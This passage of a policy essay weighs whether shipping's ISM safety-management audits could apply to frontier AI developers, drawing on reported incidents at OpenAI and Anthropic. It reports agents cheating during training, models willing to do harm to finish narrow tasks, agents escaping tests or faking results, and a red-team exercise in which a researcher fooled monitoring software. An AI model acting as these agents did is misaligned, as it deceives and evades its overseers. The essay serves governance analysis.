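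The first of these incidents happened in April, about three months before anyone noticed. In a letter, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, argues that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggests its systems would have caught them. Nobody can prove that the systems would have missed the incidents, but Anthropic only started looking because of OpenAI's disclosure.

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports another, longer lapse, in which Anthropic's filters against help with biological weapons did not cover 133 million chats with contractors from May 2025 until April 2026.

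### What an auditor could have found

| Failure | Missing part of an SMS | Could an audit have found it? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's leaders did not grasp what a team had seen in May | Reporting | Perhaps, by following one earlier report from the team to the leaders |
| On-call staff let the tests continue on 27 June | Clear authority to stop work, and rules for using it | Yes, by asking who can stop a test and on what grounds |
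| OpenAI restarted the tests without understanding the message board | Management of change | Only if the auditor had examined a similar restart |
| OpenAI's monitoring did not cover the tests | Checking that controls work | Yes, by comparing a list of tests with a list of monitored work |
| Anthropic and Irregular misunderstood each other about internet access | Control of contractors | Yes, by asking who checks the connection before a test |
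| Anthropic's filters did not cover some chats for eleven months | Checking that controls work | Yes, by asking for proof that the filters ran everywhere |

These judgements benefit from hindsight, and they depend on the auditor choosing the right subject at the right time. Agents left their first note on OpenAI's message board on 12 May, 57 days before they built the new one in July. A single annual audit would have had about a one in six chance of falling within that period, but it would almost certainly have fallen within the eleven months when Anthropic's filters were incomplete.

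The evidence about OpenAI's management comes mostly from OpenAI. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt for the research group Redwood Research, but their investigation did not cover OpenAI's response to the warnings. Still, the companies' remedies support the diagnosis. OpenAI is writing clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern and who can stop or restart a run. Anthropic now asks outside testers to check that an environment is sealed before each test and to monitor it in real time.

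Bad organisation is only part of the explanation, however. In July Anthropic called its incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment (getting a model to act as its developers intend). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published a month later, blamed both. Some models had concluded that real systems were part of the exercise, and were willing to do harm to finish a narrow task. OpenAI also found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for cheating. Better management could have caught these problems sooner, but might not have prevented them.

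### Promises that a company can withdraw

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, according to its summary of its voluntary commitments. The policy came to include a promise to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards, but Anthropic dropped that promise in February 2026. Under the new version, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

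Anthropic now sets itself public goals in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, and publishes a risk report every three to six months, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). Outsiders can learn more from these documents than from what most shipping companies reveal about their safety management. But Anthropic can change its goals, and it has changed the one that would have burdened it most.

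The change has a reasonable defence, which is that a developer that pauses alone may let a less careful rival overtake it. That is also the best argument for a compulsory rule, because a pause puts a company at less of a disadvantage if its competitors face the same conditions. Anthropic itself says it wants the industry to adopt a lawful and verifiable way to coordinate its pace.

AI developers sometimes pause work voluntarily. After the summer's incidents, OpenAI stopped some of its training for a time, and Anthropic suspended outside cybersecurity tests and its riskier training tasks. Each company decided for itself when it was safe to start again. By contrast, if a port detains a ship for a serious failure of safety management, the ship can't leave until the flag State has audited it.

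### Hazards that nobody fully understands

The most serious objection to copying shipping's rules is probably that AI developers often can't explain why a model does what it does, whereas shipping companies know how equipment such as a fuel valve works.

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) compares five fields, including nuclear power, aviation and finance. All five combine probability estimates with firm guarantees against the worst outcomes. For example, an engineer can calculate how much pressure a reactor's containment building will withstand. Developers can't offer similar guarantees for today's models, because training adjusts billions of numbers to fit data, and nobody designs the resulting mechanism part by part.

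Anthropic's experience supports the objection. Its checks before release did not detect the degree of misalignment that the incidents revealed, and in a later assessment Anthropic calls the subject "unsettled science". Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that, according to researchers, better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

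A defender of the shipping approach can reply that the ISM Code doesn't require companies to fully understand every hazard. It was a response to human error, which is also hard to predict. Making sure that someone acted on the alert of 27 June did not require OpenAI to understand why its agents cheated.

This reply is right about reporting and authority, but an ISM certificate is backed by technical surveys and officers' licences, and a certificate for AI management would have far less to back it. If a ship's crew reports a faulty pump, the office can order a part that is known to work. A developer's office could handle a report about a deceptive model perfectly and still be unable to fix the model, because nobody knows a reliable way to do it.

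An AI version of the Code would therefore need a rule for cases where the company doesn't understand the problem, and the obvious rule is to stop. OpenAI has adopted such a rule for serious alerts that staff can't explain within 30 minutes, but it hasn't promised to stop a whole project if the cause remains unknown for months.

### A five-year certificate and a new model every few months

A DOC is valid for up to five years and is checked yearly, but Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit finding about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks.

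The objection is strongest for findings about a particular model. A company's reporting rules and the authority of its managers usually change more slowly, so a certificate that lasts longer makes more sense for them. Even so, AI companies can outgrow their controls quickly. By spring 2026 Anthropic was creating training environments (the tasks in which a model learns through rewards) faster than it could check them. In April it stopped all changes to them for about a month and found problems in more than 10%. It put those back into use only after fixing them.

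The freeze shows that a fast-moving developer can practise management of change, although it delayed Anthropic by a month and missed some problems. Some staff had dismissed correct warnings from the monitoring software as false alarms.

A regulator could borrow shipping's interim certificates. It could issue one for a much more capable model, or after a large increase in what agents can access, and require a short audit before full approval. It would be hard to decide which changes require an interim certificate, because developers alter their systems every day and could describe almost any change as minor.

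### Finding auditors and letting them in

The Hugging Face investigation gives some idea of how hard AI audits can be. Wijk and colleagues planned to spend two days at OpenAI, but the company invited them back twice, for a total of six days. They had about 1,300 extremely long records of individual agents' work, and they relied heavily on AI tools to read them. They describe these tools as often unreliable.

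Wijk and colleagues took no payment, although they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI set the scope and could remove non-public information from their report. They say it removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from the cases they note. They also admit that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators influenced some of their drafting decisions, though they stand by their findings.

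Investigators need to worry about pleasing the company only because it can refuse to invite them. The NTSB did not have to please Synergy before publishing its report on the *Dali*. METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst AI incidents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR has documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, escaped tests or faked results.

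The shortage of auditors is a problem, but AI regulators could probably solve it more easily than shipping regulators could. Shipping authorities have to cover fleets spread across the world, while only a few companies train the most capable AI models. A public body could therefore keep inspectors at each company, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission does at power plants, though it would have to offer salaries that compete with the developers'.

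Outsiders can also do useful work when a developer gives them internal access. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes how a METR researcher spent weeks at Anthropic playing a misbehaving model to test the software that monitors the company's agents. The researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort, but they would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and planning. A developer can act on findings like these, which a certificate usually doesn't provide.

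### A certificate that reassures too much

In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) warn against "symbolic compliance", in which an organisation carries out safety procedures without checking whether they reduce risk. They count some audits of AI models and much of developers' documentation as examples.

A company can have a false sense of security even if its safety work is sincere. In spring 2026 Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and set each team strict conditions for returning to its old job. Most teams had met them by early summer. An auditor who visited in June would have seen a large, well-organised and well-documented effort. Yet Anthropic now says this work did not cover its safety tests, especially those that outside companies ran, and that is where the incidents happened.

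An auditor could reduce this danger by testing what people do. Ships have to hold fire drills, and a developer could hold an equivalent. The auditor would arrange a realistic false alert at three in the morning, without telling the staff on duty, and measure how long they took to stop the test. This would show more about the company's readiness than a written rule about alerts. The drill still wouldn't cover a part of the business that nobody had thought to include, so the auditor should start with a full list of the company's models and tests.

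### The cost to smaller companies

Large firms can spread the cost of compliance over more revenue. By Brundage and colleagues' estimate, a basic audit costs up to $600,000. That is 0.12% of annual revenue for a developer that earns $500 million, the threshold in California's law, but 12% for a start-up that earns $5 million.

A revenue threshold protects start-ups, but it also exempts a company that builds a dangerous model before selling anything. A threshold based on computing power would cover most such companies, and a company that can afford to train a frontier model can usually afford an audit. Delay may be a greater burden than the audit. A rich company can work on other projects while it waits for approval, but a small company with a single product can't. The regulator could help by committing to deadlines for its own decisions.

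### What nuclear power and aviation can teach

Researchers disagree about how much AI has in common with other dangerous industries. Kroll and colleagues argue that AI is less novel than many people in the field assume. Before disasters such as the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, some people knew about the danger, but the organisation did not act. The missed alerts at OpenAI fit that pattern well.

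*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear technology. Skeptics of the comparison point out that AI is software with thousands of uses, that private companies lead its development, that it changes quickly and is hard to monitor, and that countries disagree about its dangers. Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful without a close match, for instance by showing that a policy will fail because the two cases differ.

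Many of the criticisms Hatz describes concern international control, such as proposals for an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency. An inspector can count containers of uranium much more easily than copies of a model. Hatz finds the work on domestic safety rules more optimistic, and it covers topics closer to the ISM Code, such as risk management and learning from incidents. Lessons about running a company therefore seem safer to borrow than lessons about enforcing rules across borders.

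### What could take the place of a port?

A ship has to enter a port to unload, and the authorities there can detain it whatever flag it flies. An AI model reaches its customers over the internet without having to stop for inspection, so a regulator would need another way to put pressure on the developer.

The closest equivalent to detaining a ship in port is denying a developer access to a market. The European Commission can already order a developer to withdraw a model from sale in the EU, wherever the company is based. But this power would have done little about the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI did not intend to release the model that did most of the damage. A port can detain a ship that is unsafe for its own crew, whereas a ban on sales only affects the products a developer offers to customers.

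Governments could regulate models that developers use only internally by controlling access to computing power. A law could bar cloud companies from renting large amounts of computing power, and chip makers from supplying chips, to any developer without a valid safety certificate. Hatz reports supporters' argument that governments can control chips in a way that they can't control data or software, because chips are physical objects from a concentrated supply chain.

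Blocking a developer's supply of new chips would be a blunter tool than detaining a ship. The developer could still use the chips it already has, and Google designs its own chips and runs its own data centres. Chips are also harder to detect than radioactive material. Once someone has copied or published a trained model's files, others can run the model with much less computing power than the developer needed to train it.

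Governments can also refuse to buy from a developer that fails an audit. That would matter to a company with large public contracts, but not much to one that sells mainly to consumers.

Insurance works in shipping partly because insurers can make valid certificates a condition of cover. An AI developer without suitable insurance can generally keep operating, and some insurers have asked to exclude AI risks altogether. Brundage and colleagues urge governments to decide on those requests quickly, and to require explicit cover for AI risks when they buy from frontier developers. A stronger option would be to adapt nuclear liability law, which often makes the operator responsible for an accident and requires it to carry insurance. Insurers would still struggle to price cover for a kind of disaster that has never happened.

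A licence to train frontier models, combined with inspectors who can enter the company and stop a training run, would be closer to port detention than any of these indirect tools. But the government would have to be willing to use these powers against some of its country's most valuable companies.

### Could developers choose a lenient country?

A shipowner can move a ship to another flag while keeping the same office, crew and routes. Frontier developers would find it harder to move, because they depend on huge data centres, reliable electricity and specialist staff. A company could register elsewhere without moving any of these, but a sensible law would apply based on where the company trains or sells its models, not where it is registered.

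Compulsory AI rules are too new to show whether companies would leave to avoid them. A more immediate danger is that countries may weaken their rules to attract AI investment, much as flag States compete for ships, so that companies have no need to leave. In shipping, port inspections limit the damage from this competition. Large markets could do something similar by applying the same safety rules to foreign and domestic developers, but that would leave out companies that publish their models for anyone to download and companies that use their best models only internally.

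An international agreement could close more of these gaps, but it would have to offer something to countries that are behind in AI. Hatz describes how the Soviet Union saw a 1946 American plan for international control of atomic energy as an attempt to preserve the American lead, and rejected it. China could take the same view of an AI agreement that restricts chips.

### Which features would transfer

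The duties inside the company transfer best to AI developers. A developer can name one company as responsible for each test, even if contractors run it, and give a safety officer direct access to the board. It can also require staff to report near misses, follow each report until someone has fixed the cause, and audit its own work every year. None of these measures requires understanding how a model works internally, and the summer's incidents suggest they would have helped.

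Other features would need changes:

- The certificate should lapse or trigger a new audit after a major change, as well as after a set number of years.
- It should cover internal models, tests and contractors from the start.
- Management of change, which the ISM Code mostly leaves out, should be a central duty.
- The authority to stop work can't rest with one person like a ship's master, because thousands of agents may be running at once. Several people on each shift would need it, with software that can stop a run if nobody responds.
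- A regulator should assign the auditors, and they should have a legal right to enter the company and publish what they find.

Port State control doesn't transfer to AI, because there is no single place where a foreign inspector can hold a model until its developer fixes the fault. AI also lacks a body of technical standards like the one ISM auditors can take for granted. Shipping regulators added management audits to decades of rules on hulls, engines and lifeboats, while AI regulators would have to introduce the audits before anyone has agreed on the equivalent rules for models.
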